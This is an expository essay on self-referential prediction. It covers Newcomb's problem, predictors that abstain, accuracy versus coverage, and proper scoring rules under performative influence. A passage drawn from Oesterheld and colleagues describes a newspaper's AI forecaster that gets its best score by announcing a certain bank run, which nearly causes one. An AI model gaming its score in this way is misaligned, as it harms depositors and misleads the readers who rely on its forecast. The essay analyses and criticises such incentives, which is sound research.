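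Suspending judgement can also make decisions harder. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek compares an option that pays $1,000,000 if some statement G is true and nothing otherwise with an option that pays nothing. The first is clearly better, but you can't calculate its expected value if you have no credence in G. Arguably, this choice needs no calculation, since the first option can't turn out worse. But if the first option costs $300,000, someone with no credence in G needs another way to decide.

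### Predicting a choice while making it

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued for a similar abstention in ordinary decisions. They held that while you are deciding what to do, you should assign no probability to the acts you are choosing between. A diner deciding between red and white wine should therefore not think she is 70% likely to order red. The waiter may think so, and so may she before she starts deliberating.

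Their first argument depends on measuring credences by bets. As Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, explains it, your willingness to bet on your own act depends on what you would gain from the bet and how much you like the act, not on the odds. Suppose a glass of red is worth £3 to the diner and a glass of white £2.50. Someone offers her a ticket that pays a prize if she orders white. Without the ticket, she would order red. With it, she can order white and collect the prize, so she should pay any price up to 50p less than the prize:

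| Prize for ordering white | Most she would pay | Share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 50p | Nothing | 0% |
| £1 | 50p | 50% |
| £10 | £9.50 | 95% |
| £100 | £99.50 | 99.5% |

These percentages can't measure her credence that she will order white, because they depend on the size of the prize and a probability would not. She would also pay up to £1 for a ticket that pays £1 if she orders red, so her credences for the two wines would add up to 150%.

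Joyce replied in 2002 that the argument relies on a poor model of how to measure belief. The ticket gives the diner a new reason to order white, so its price can't measure how likely she was to order it before the offer. This flaw in the measurement doesn't show that she had no credence. Levi can insist that a credence is just a disposition to bet. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) therefore calls such disagreements largely terminological. The thesis holds on the betting model that goes back to Frank Ramsey, but fails on a trivial extension of that model.

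Hájek points out that people do compare the probabilities of their options while deliberating. The diner can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that a shot of petrol is less likely still. If you are choosing between jobs at two universities and one raises its salary offer by $10,000, you naturally think you are more likely to accept that job, even before you decide.

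The second argument is that such probabilities are no use in making the choice, because the person deciding only needs to know what each option would lead to. The diner should order red because it is worth 50p more to her, whether she thinks she is 10% or 90% likely to order it.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives an example in which you predict your own action without deciding on it. Neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts and behaviour, and they tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go for a walk, but you haven't decided to. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but you base that view on reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely.

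This shows that predicting an act is different from deciding on it, but not that you can't do both. Joyce accepted that beliefs about your own act don't help to justify it, but he thought they were essential to any plausible account of human agency and freedom. Such beliefs can also matter for other questions. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has a credence that she will worry, it must equal his credence that he will choose Iraq. So if the thesis is right, he can't have any view about how likely she is to worry. If he has a twin who he thinks will choose as he does, he can't have a credence about the twin's choice either.

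Hájek adds that, on this thesis, your credences about your options would vanish when you started deliberating and reappear when you finished, without any new evidence about what you will do. He acknowledges that his opponents can accept this. Levi continued to maintain, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, that no one can coherently deliberate about an act and predict it at the same time. In a reply to Hájek, Katia Vavova describes the thesis more modestly, as the view that it is irrational to take such predictions into account when you deliberate. This version is easier to defend, because an 80% chance that you will break your diet tonight is no reason to break it. But a rule against using that probability as a reason doesn't forbid you to have it.

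### Two different reasons to abstain

Spohn and Levi's reason for abstaining applies even when a fixed point exists, so they would still tell the diner to assign no probability to either wine while she deliberates in the following two cases. If she would order red whatever she expected, the reaction function is flat, and a credence of 1 in red is self-consistent. If she would instead carry out whichever decision she made, she has two selfconsistent answers, because she would be right if she became certain of red by deciding on it, and the same is true of white. She would choose between them by asking which wine she prefers.

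Both problems can arise together. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent's act is sometimes impossible to predict, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't decide at random. Suppose a man tries to predict whether he will raise his hand and then does the opposite of what he predicted. Because he makes the prediction himself, he can't keep it secret from himself, as a predictor could keep a forecast secret from the contrarian voter. To avoid the problem, he would have to stop predicting or stop defying his predictions.

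Alex and the diner both have beliefs about something that depends on their own state of mind, which creates a difficulty that an onlooker doesn't face. The waiter can estimate the chance that the diner will order red, and Alex's friend can say that α is false while Alex suspends judgement. If the waiter told the diner his estimate, she could agree with it and still choose freely, but if Alex agreed with her friend that α is false, α would become true.

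## What perfect accuracy means for a predictor who may abstain

A predictor that may decline to answer can truthfully claim never to be wrong, but the claim may be worth very little. "It is never wrong" can mean any of three things:

1. *A clean record.* No prediction it has issued so far has turned out false.
2. *Soundness.* Every prediction it could issue is guaranteed to be true.
3. *Soundness and totality.* It answers every question in its domain, and always correctly.

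Soundness implies a clean record, but a predictor can also get one by luck. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right. Soundness doesn't imply totality. The halting tester that sometimes replies "I don't know", for example, is sound but not total.

A predictor who never speaks makes no false predictions, so she is sound, but she isn't total. A predictor who has to tell a contrarian what he will do next can't be both. Calling her "never wrong" can therefore mean at most that she is sound, and we also need to know her coverage.

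### Newcomb's problem

The best-known reliable predictor in philosophy comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Gardner later printed Nozick's restatement of the puzzle and his comments on letters from *Scientific American* readers in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

A player faces two boxes. The small box contains $1,000, and the large one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the large one. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted her choice. It put the million in the large box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both. She knows all this but can't see into the large box.

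The argument for her taking the large box alone is that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen her choice, and people who take only that box almost always get the million. The argument for taking both is that the predictor has already filled the large box or left it empty, and in either case the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the large box alone.

The first argument doesn't need a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the player makes. On average, taking the large box alone brings p × $1,000,000, while taking both brings

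p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000.

As many of the magazine's readers worked out, the first amount is larger whenever p is above 0.5005. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think an infallible predictor makes a difference to the problem, and attributes the temptation to think so to a well-documented cognitive illusion. That argument is about what the player should do, not about whether an infallible predictor could exist, which depends on what the player can see.

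In the original problem, the player doesn't see the prediction. Unless she can work it out, as Scriven's contrarian tried to do, she will make the same choice whatever the large box contains, so exactly one of the two predictions is correct. Nozick also considered a version in which the large box has a transparent back and someone else has been staring into it for a week. He thought this made no significant difference to the player's decision. It also makes no difference to the predictor, as long as the onlooker doesn't tell the player what is in the box.

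### When the player can see the prediction

Now suppose that the player can see into both boxes. As before, the predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that she will take that box alone. The contents of the box now announce the prediction, because a full box means "alone" and an empty one means "both". There are four ways a player can respond, represented here by four women:

| Player | If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Self-consistent predictions |
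|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Takes it alone | Takes it alone | One: "alone" |
| Bea | Takes both | Takes both | One: "both" |
| Cleo | Takes it alone | Takes both | Two |
| Dot | Takes both | Takes it alone | None |

Ada and Bea are easy to predict, since neither pays attention to what she sees. Cleo might act from gratitude. If she sees a million dollars in the large box, she leaves the small box behind, but if the large box is empty, she sees no reason to give up the $1,000. The predictor will be right about her whichever prediction it makes, so it can save money by leaving the large box empty for every player like Cleo and still be perfectly accurate.

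Dot wants to prove the predictor wrong. When the large box is full, she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. When it is empty, she takes only that box and gives up $1,000. Some people would accept that loss. The novelist Isaac Asimov wrote to the magazine that he would take both boxes as a vote for free will, and was willing to give up a million dollars for it. In the transparent version, taking both boxes when the large one was empty would confirm the prediction. To prove the predictor wrong, he would have to take only the empty box, which would cost him just $1,000.

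As with the contrarian voter, knowing exactly how Dot would respond doesn't help the predictor. Asking only for a predictor that is usually right doesn't help either, because it will be wrong every time it has to play against Dot under these rules. Four of the first 148 readers to write in argued that the predictor can't exist because assuming it does leads to a contradiction. They were mistaken about the original problem, but would have been right about a transparent version in which the predictor has to play against everyone, including Dot.

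A player who isn't a contrarian can also make every permitted prediction wrong. One reader said that he would take only the small box, so neither "alone" nor "both" would be true of him, whatever he saw. The election forecaster who could only name a winner had the same problem. The predictor can solve it by adding "small box only" to the permitted answers. A longer list wouldn't help with Dot, who would still do something other than what the predictor announced.

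### What a predictor can do about Dot

The simplest solution is for the predictor to identify Dot in advance and refuse to play with her. Dot then gets nothing, while Bea gets $1,000. The predictor's answers keep their original meaning, so an onlooker who sees an empty box can be sure that the player will take both boxes.

The predictor can also switch to a conditional forecast. In the forum post *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, a perfect predictor considers only what the player would do if she saw the million, and fills the box if she would take only that box. Exactly one such forecast is correct for each of the four women. Ada and Cleo get $1,000,000 each and Bea gets $1,000. Dot would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves the box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. Her choice doesn't refute the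 forecast, which was only about what she would do with a full box.

The choice of condition matters a great deal to the players. Suppose the predictor instead asked what each player would do on seeing an *empty* box, and filled it if she would take it alone. The predictor could still be perfectly accurate, but Dot would find a full box and leave with $1,001,000, while Cleo would get only $1,000.

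As in the epidemic example, a conditional forecast goes unchecked if its condition never occurs. Suppose a predictor must forecast what players would do with a full box. A fraud who knew nothing about the players could leave every large box empty and never be caught in an error. To expose him, the organisers would have to fill some of the boxes at random, regardless of his forecasts.

Another option is to penalise players who can't be predicted. Nozick's original statement of the problem included a proviso for players who randomise, which he repeated in his piece for Gardner. If the predictor foresees that a player will base her choice on a random event, such as a coin toss, it leaves the large box empty. Without the proviso, tossing a coin would be a good strategy. If the predictor could only guess and filled the large box half the time, a player who tossed a coin would get an average of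 $500,500. The proviso cuts this to $500.

As it stands, the proviso doesn't apply to Dot, because she follows a fixed rule. But the predictor could extend it to anyone who would do the opposite of what the box indicates. An empty box would then mean "You will take both, or you are someone who randomises or defies." This is true of Dot even when she takes only the empty box. She could make it false only by taking the large box alone whatever she saw, but then she would be like Ada, and the box would be full.

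Dot receives an empty box under both the conditional rule and the extended proviso. In both cases, the predictor avoids error by making an empty box less informative, so an onlooker can no longer tell from it what the player will do. Refusing to play with Dot avoids this problem but leaves some people out. The penalty may also reduce the number of contrarians if players hear about it beforehand. Dot would gain $1,000 by behaving like Bea and $1,000,000 by behaving like Ada, so she will stay a contrarian only if she values defiance more than that.

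### Is the original puzzle self-referential?

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, claims that Newcomb's problem is a version of the liar paradox even when the large box is closed. The argument reduces the problem to two statements:

- The player chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts.
- The predictor predicts whatever the player chooses.

If the predictor is reliable, substituting the second statement into the first implies that the player chooses the opposite of whatever she chooses, just as the liar sentence is true if and only if it isn't true. On this "no-box" view, neither choice is right, because the problem is incoherent.

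Slezak supports this with a comparison to the prisoner's dilemma. The player seems to face an opponent, the predictor, but the predictor's move is a copy of her own, so she is in effect playing against herself. To work out what the predictor has done, she has to work out what she will choose, which is what she was trying to decide.

The flaw in this argument is its first statement, which describes Dot. The player in Newcomb's problem need not want to do the opposite of what the predictor expects, and without that assumption the substitution produces no contradiction. Ada, for example, takes only the large box, and the predictor can consistently predict this.

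A defender of the argument might say that anyone who takes both boxes is hoping for $1,001,000, which she can get only if the prediction is wrong. Nozick had already answered a similar suggestion from readers who saw taking both boxes as an attempt to outwit the predictor. People who accept the argument for taking both expect to get only $1,000. They still think taking both is the best choice, because the large box is already empty and they would otherwise get nothing. The predictor is right about them, as with Bea.

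In a different account by the philosopher Simon Burgess, a state of the player's brain causes both the prediction and her choice. Before the predictor examines her brain, she can influence the prediction by committing to take only the large box. Slezak calls this a futile attempt to trick the predictor, like the servant's in W. Somerset Maugham's story, who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night. If a player planned to commit and then change her mind, a reliable predictor would foresee that too.

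In reply, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) defends the problem as legitimate and compares it to the *toxin puzzle*. Someone offers you a large sum if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next day that will make you ill but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, so you have a reason to intend to drink it but no reason to do so once the money is yours. Similarly, a player may have a reason to intend to take only the large box, but no reason to do so when the time comes. It is hard to form an intention that you expect to have no reason to carry out, but this is a conflict between reasons at two different times, not a contradiction in the description of the game.

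Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, also starts from an analogy between truth and choice, but uses it to propose a rule for rational agents. The rule, called *acyclicity*, blocks the kind of self-referring reasoning that leads to paradox. Gaifman defends it on grounds of coherence and uses the paradoxes to illustrate what can happen to an agent who breaks it. On such an approach, the player should avoid circular reasoning and can do so without giving up the problem.

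*Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (Slezak, 2013) also proposes an experiment, which it describes as easy to carry out and as convincing support for the no-box view. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity that begins around 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding. A computer could use this signal to put the million in the large box, or leave it empty, just before the player thinks she has made her choice.

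If anything, such an experiment would count against it, because a game that people can play in a laboratory for real money can't have contradictory rules. The experiment might support a narrower claim, close to Levi's, that a player can't use a prediction of her own choice while she is making that choice. The apparatus would also fail against Dot if the box were transparent. She decides only after seeing what is in the box, so the electrodes would have no decision to detect until it was too late to fill the box.

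### Accuracy and coverage

Suppose 1,000 people come to play the transparent game. Of these, 40 are contrarians like Dot, and the predictor can read the other 960 perfectly. Its accuracy depends on whom it agrees to play with:

| Whom it plays with | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 960 | 96% | 100% |
| Everyone except the 40 contrarians | 960 | 960 | 100% | 96% |
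| One player like Ada | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.1% |

If the predictor answers everyone, its accuracy can't exceed 96%, however much it knows. Turning away the 40 contrarians raises its accuracy to 100% by removing 40 false predictions, without adding any correct ones. A predictor that plays only one easy opponent also has 100% accuracy, so that figure means little until we know the coverage.

Coverage also depends on who chooses the questions. If the predictor selects its own players, it can exclude the contrarians, so that they never count as abstentions, and report 100% accuracy and coverage. Its record would look exactly like that of a predictor that made a prediction for everyone in town.

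### What a perfect record proves

A run of 960 correct predictions is strong evidence that the predictor is seldom wrong about players of this kind, but it doesn't prove soundness. A predictor with a 0.3% chance of error each time would still make 960 predictions without a mistake about once in 18 attempts. Soundness is a claim about every prediction the predictor could make, so proving it takes an argument about how the predictor works. There is such an argument for the halting tester, because it replies "yes" only after the program has stopped.

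We also can't learn anything from the record about the people the predictor turned away. This matters to a town council that wants forecasts about all its citizens, but it matters less to a player accepted through the same selection as earlier players, because the record is about people like her.

An offer to play gives a person evidence about whether she will defy the predictor. Suppose 1,000 people are each 90% sure that they would defy it, and 900 of them would. If the predictor turns away 90% of these contrarians and nobody else, it offers the game to 90 contrarians and 100 others. A person who receives an offer should then lower her estimate that she will defy the predictor from 90% to 90/190, or about 47%. If the predictor let through only one contrarian in a hundred, her estimate should fall to 9/109, or about 8%. If it never made a mistake, she would have to conclude that she won't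 defy it, however determined she feels.

She can draw this conclusion only if she knows how the predictor selects players, and knowing that may change what she does. Someone who would have acted like Ada might be insulted by the offer, since it implies that she is predictable, and decide to act like Dot. The predictor must then turn her away too, although it could safely have played with her had it kept its policy secret. A predictor that explains its refusals may therefore have lower coverage than one that doesn't, just as the bank analyst's silence did more harm once depositors knew her rule.

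Even a perfect record with full coverage may not show that a predictor knows anything about its players. If all 1,000 players were like Cleo, a predictor that filled the boxes by tossing a coin would be right every time, because each player does whatever the box indicates. To test for such knowledge, we have to count the players for whom a different prediction would have been wrong.

An imperfect predictor's accuracy should be compared with that of an uninformed guess. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports predicting participants' decisions from their mouse movements with 73% accuracy. Of the readers in Gardner's column who chose one of the two options, 89 favoured taking the large box alone and 37 favoured taking both, so always guessing "alone" would have been right for about 71% of them. If the experiment's participants were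 divided in the same way, the mouse movements added very little, whereas 73% would be a large improvement on guessing if they were evenly divided.

### Refusals that hide ordinary failure

Suppose a second predictor also faces 1,000 players, including 40 contrarians. Another 100 are each like either Ada or Bea, but the predictor can't tell which. If it played with them, it would be wrong about half the time. It therefore refuses these 100 and the 40 contrarians, and predicts the other 860 correctly. Its accuracy is 100% and its coverage is 86%. It then falsely announces that all 140 were contrarians, whom nobody could have predicted.

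The organisers can't tell from the record whether this is true, but they can find out by letting some of the 140 play, tossing a coin to decide whether to fill each large box. A contrarian will always do the opposite of what the box indicates, while a player like Ada or Bea will do so only half the time. We would therefore expect 90 of the 140 to do the opposite, or about 64%, made up of the 40 contrarians and half of the other 100. If the organisers test ten of the 140 at random, the chance that all ten do the opposite is only about 1%. If even one player does what the box indicates, the predictor's excuse was false for that player.

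Without such a test, a predictor has an incentive to blame its hardest cases on contrariness. Instead of admitting that it could not tell what a person would do, it can claim that she would have done the opposite of whatever it predicted. That claim is itself a strong prediction about her, so it can be tested.

A claim of perfect accuracy that others could check would have to specify who chose the questions, which answers were possible, and whether the people concerned could learn the predictions. It would also have to give the coverage, the score of an uninformed guess, and some evidence about the refusals. For the transparent game, it might run like this:

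*The organisers chose 1,000 people by lot. Each had to take either both boxes or the large box alone. Beforehand, the predictor gave the organisers a sealed list that said "alone" for 600 people, "both" for 360 and "contrarian" for 40. It set the boxes for the first 960, and all of them chose as listed. Always guessing "alone" would have been right for 600 of them. The organisers set the boxes for the other 40 by tossing a coin, and all 40 did the opposite of what they saw.*

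This still doesn't show how many of the 960 were like Cleo. To find out, the organisers could secretly pick a random sample of them, empty their full boxes and fill their empty ones. Ada and Bea would still choose as listed, but Cleo's choice would change with the contents of her box.

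## Whether a forecaster should abstain: scores and consequences

Most forecasters don't have to be infallible. Their employers pay or rank them by a score, so whether they abstain depends on how the penalty for a poor forecast compares with the penalty for abstaining. But a forecast that changes the outcome can also save lives or cause deaths, and the forecast with the best score may not have the best consequences.

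### What an accuracy score rewards

A *scoring rule* is a formula that rewards or penalises a forecast according to what then happens. A badly chosen rule encourages people to misreport what they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public events, gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes that a fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on 6 will score 0.72 on average if she reports 17%, but 0.80 if she reports 5%, because she has then given more probability to the more likely result.

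A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster can never expect to do better than by reporting the probability she believes, and *strictly proper* if she expects to do worse with any other report. The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which penalises her by (p − y)², where p is her forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, her expected penalty is

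q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures her error. The second measures how uncertain the event is, from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1/4 for a coin toss. If her forecast has no influence, q is fixed, so she can reduce only the first term, which she does by announcing q. If it does have influence, q = R(p) and both terms depend on what she announces, so she can lower her penalty by being more accurate or by making the outcome easier to predict.

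### Chow's rule

A forecaster may also be allowed to abstain at a fixed penalty c. Under *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow worked out for machines that recognise printed characters, she abstains if her lowest expected penalty from answering is greater than c. For example, if a scanner assigns an 80% probability to a smudged character being an 8, and the penalty for a mistake is 1, the expected penalty for answering "8" is 0.2. The scanner should pass the character to a human reader if the penalty for doing so is less than 0.2.

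In the threshold example, every announcement is wrong by at least 1/2, so the forecaster's lowest penalty is 1/4, which she gets by announcing 1/2. She should therefore abstain if c is below 1/4 and announce 1/2 if c is above it.

But a correct forecast of 50% on a fair coin also has an expected penalty of 1/4. If c is below 1/4, she abstains on both the coin and the epidemic. If c is above 1/4, she forecasts 50% for both, although she knows that this is wrong for the epidemic. So no choice of c reliably makes her forecast the coin and abstain on the epidemic. The logarithmic score, which penalises her by −ln of the probability she gave to what happened, has the same defect, with ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in place of 1/4.

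### Better scores from worse forecasts

Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, it may not get the best score. Suppose a critic forecasts whether a new play will still be running in a year. A confident forecast sells tickets, so the play's chance is

R(p) = 60% + p/4.

The self-consistent forecast is 80%, with an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the critic announces 95% instead, the play's chance of success rises to 83.75%, and the expected penalty is 0.1125² + 0.8375 × 0.1625 ≈ 0.149. Her forecast is now off by about 11 percentage points, but her expected penalty is lower because she has made the play's success more certain.

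In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this defect for some reaction functions, including ones that dampen the forecast's influence and have only one fixed point. They also show that, for smooth reaction functions drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never gets the best score.

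The size of the error depends on the rule and on the audience. Let G(p) be the expected score of a correct forecast of p, where higher is better, and let g be the slope of G. One can write any proper score for a yes-or-no question as

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

Put R(p) in place of q. At the best-scoring forecast, if it lies between 0 and 1 and everything is smooth, the derivative is zero:

g′(p)(R(p) − p) + g(p)R′(p) = 0,

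so

|p − R(p)| = |g(p)R′(p)| / g′(p).

For the squared penalty, G(p) = −p(1 − p), so g(p) = 2p − 1 and g′(p) = 2. The error is then |R′(p)| × |p − 1/2|, which is at most half the slope of the reaction. In the play example, the error is 1/4 of 45 percentage points, or the 11.25 points found above. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar bound for any number of outcomes. The bound is not useful in the threshold example, where the reaction jumps.

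For yes-or-no questions, a different score can make the error as small as one likes. If G(p) = e^(kp), then g/g′ = 1/k, and the error is at most the slope of the reaction divided by k. With k = 100, the critic's error would be at most a quarter of a percentage point. But the same small misreport would lower her expected score about 17 million times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2. As Oesterheld and colleagues put it, one would have to reward a human expert with millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. They prove that every score with such small errors has very unequal stakes at different probabilities, and that with three outcomes no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

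They also simulated 948 random linear reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a distance of 0.1 away from the resulting probabilities, about the same as moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

A bank-run example from the same paper shows how bad the best-scoring forecast can be for everyone else. A newspaper's AI system announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and the readers' reaction makes the actual probability

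R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

There are three self-consistent forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the squared penalty, the system faces these choices:

| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The system gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run almost certain. A forecast of 10% would have been exactly right and given the bank a 90% chance of avoiding a run. Allowing the system to abstain at a penalty of 0.06 would not change its choice, because its score for announcing a certain run, 0.054, is still lower.

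### Scoring conditional forecasts

The epidemic forecaster can answer correctly with conditional forecasts, but she may have no reason to report them truthfully if she is scored on accuracy. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose a firm can choose between two projects, one with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance, and picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the firm picks the first project and her expected penalty is 0.25. If she reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the firm picks the second and her expected penalty falls to 0.1875. Her forecast for the chosen project is correct, and her false forecast is never tested because the firm doesn't pursue the first project.

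Forecasting websites leave the same gap. The crowd-forecasting site GJ Open voids a conditional question if its condition does not occur, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Metaculus does the same.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no scoring rule that uses only the forecast and the outcome, and meets a mild condition, solves this problem for every audience. Suppose an event has a 50% chance under one option and is certain under another. The audience picks the first option if the forecaster reports both probabilities correctly, but picks the second if she reports 90% for it instead of 100%. Her squared-error penalty is 0.25 if she reports honestly and (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if she misreports, so she has a reason to misreport even the probability that will be tested against the outcome.

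One remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well her audience does. If the firm gives her a share of its profits, she gains nothing by steering it to the worse project. If the firm also knows the minimum difference in value between the projects, it can add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make steering worthwhile.

Another remedy is to penalise only her error, (p − q)², and ignore the uncertainty of the event. Nobody knows q, but one can estimate the error from many cases with the same forecast. If the event happens in a share s of n cases, the estimate

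(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

is correct on average.

This would also repair Chow's rule. A correct forecast of 50% for a coin now has an expected penalty of 0, while a forecast of 50% in the threshold example is still penalized. If 20 districts behave as in that example and the forecaster announces 50% in each, all 20 have epidemics, so s = 1 and her penalty is 0.5² − 0 = 0.25. With c = 0.01, she should abstain unless she can get within 10 percentage points of the resulting probability, so she would forecast the coin and abstain on the epidemic. However, the method needs many similar cases, and a forecaster of epidemics may have only one.

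In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) suggests paying the forecaster a fixed salary and auditing her, with a larger expected fine the further her forecast is from the true probability before she announced it. In one of Chan's models, a forecast of near-certain victory keeps the leading candidate's supporters at home and moves the candidate's chance of winning towards 50%. If a candidate has a 90% chance and the forecaster says so, the chance falls to about 64%. The self-consistent forecast is about 78%, but she would expect to be fined for giving it. Chan acknowledges that a wrong forecast may look as plausible to an auditor as the right one, and that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

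### When skipping a question improves the score

Forecasting websites seldom set an explicit penalty for abstaining, but their rankings imply one. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, consider a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score. Answering a new question is expected to raise her average if the question's expected penalty is higher than that average, so in effect she applies Chow's rule with her average as c.

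If a forecaster's average squared error is 0.09, she should skip every question whose probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. A forecast between 30% and 70% is certain to raise her average, because she will be off by more than 0.3 whatever happens, and 0.3² is 0.09. She has reason to skip more questions as her record improves. In the threshold example, she would abstain unless her average was already worse than 0.25.

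She still has this incentive if the site compares her with other forecasters and averages the differences. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and she knows that it won't happen. A forecast of 0% would beat the crowd's score by only a few thousandths. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by more than 0.05 on average, so this correct forecast would lower a good forecaster's average.

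A site can instead add up the differences, but then forecasters can gain by answering questions they know nothing about. Because the squared penalty is convex, the penalty for the crowd's average forecast is never higher than its members' average penalty, so anyone can gain by copying that forecast. Metaculus's old points system made points even easier to gain. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports a complaint that forecasters could gain points on many questions even if they were as wrong as possible. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would gain more points than someone who spent an hour on one.

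Both sites have rules that address parts of this problem. GJ Open ranks people in its competitions by the sum of their scores relative to the crowd's median. A skipped question counts as 0, the same as matching the median, so a forecaster should answer if she expects to do better than that. But her profile still shows her average Brier score, so she still has a reason to skip questions if she cares about that number. She can't withdraw a forecast, so she can't abstain after news makes it look wrong.

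Metaculus also gives 0 for a skipped question in its tournaments, but it divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total score. Someone with 80 points gets four times as much as someone with 40, so answering more questions well pays off more than proportionally.

### Questions about a site's own forecasts

On Manifold, where people trade on predictions with play money, users can create questions about the market itself. The simplest kind pays out according to the market's own closing price. Its reaction function is R(p) = p, so every price is self-consistent and traders can agree on any number. *Self-resolving*, a page about these markets, warns that nothing ties their prices to the question they are supposed to answer. It recommends choosing at random whether to settle the question from outside evidence or cancel it. Traders then can't profit by manipulating the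 price, though good predictions also earn less.

A user could also create a market that pays out "yes" only if it closes below 50%, which would be the threshold example with traders in place of health authorities. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* lets moderators exclude self-referential markets from its rankings and stop their creators' bonuses. People can still trade in an excluded market, but their results there don't count towards their standing.

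Metaculus annuls a question if events overturn one of its key assumptions, and declares it ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened. Neither rule seems to fit an epidemic that a forecast prevented. The question would resolve "no" under the ordinary rules, and everyone who had given the epidemic a high probability would score poorly even though the warning worked.

### The case for a warning that defeats itself

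In the threshold example, the score and the consequences favour different announcements:

| What the forecaster announces | What happens | Her penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Epidemic | c |
| 50% | Epidemic | 0.25 |
| 51% | No epidemic | 0.26 |
| 100% | No epidemic | 1 |

The forecasts of 50% and 51% are both false, and their penalties differ by only 0.01. A forecaster who let an epidemic happen to reduce her penalty by that much would have misplaced priorities. Her employer could outweigh that reduction with a bonus of 0.02 for every epidemic that doesn't happen.

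A forecaster can be as much to blame for abstaining as for making a forecast. If she knows that announcing 51% would stop an epidemic, and she keeps quiet to protect her record, the people who fall ill can reasonably blame her. Sempere and Lawsen mention Ebola as a case in which the forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate one.

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported ones. It also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by that date if about 70% of patients received care in places where they were unlikely to infect others. Together, these projections were close to a conditional forecast. The whole West African outbreak ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases, so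 anyone who had heard only "1.4 million" would have thought the CDC's prediction had failed.

The gap between the projected half a million cases and the actual number doesn't measure the projection's effect. A week before the CDC published the projection, the US government had announced that it would send up to 3,000 troops. West Africans were also changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and the model may have overestimated how fast the disease would spread. The case shows that a frightening projection can precede a large response, but it doesn't show that the projection had to be false to prompt one.

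A false number has an advantage over a true conditional warning only if the authorities respond to a single figure and ignore explanations. The law on lending to fragile banks worked like that, because only a published figure above 20% triggered it. A defender of false warnings can say that people don't take them literally, and that "That bridge is going to collapse" means it will collapse unless someone repairs it. But if the authorities understand the warning that way, the forecaster can state the condition and tell the truth.

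### The case against it

The authorities asked for a probability so that they could decide for themselves. They presumably set their threshold at 1/2 because the measures, such as closing the schools for two months, also do harm. A forecaster who picks 51% because it will trigger the measures has made that decision for them and hidden this from them. She may also know less than they do about how closing the schools would affect children.

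False warnings also remove the usual check on her work. Suppose she warns of an epidemic 40 times, the authorities act each time, and no epidemic follows. The record would be the same whether all 40 outbreaks were dangerous or 30 were harmless and she exaggerated them, out of caution or because she owned shares in a vaccine company. An honest conditional forecast is also hard to check when its condition doesn't occur, but a forecaster who claims the right to publish false figures for a good cause has a ready excuse for every failed warning.

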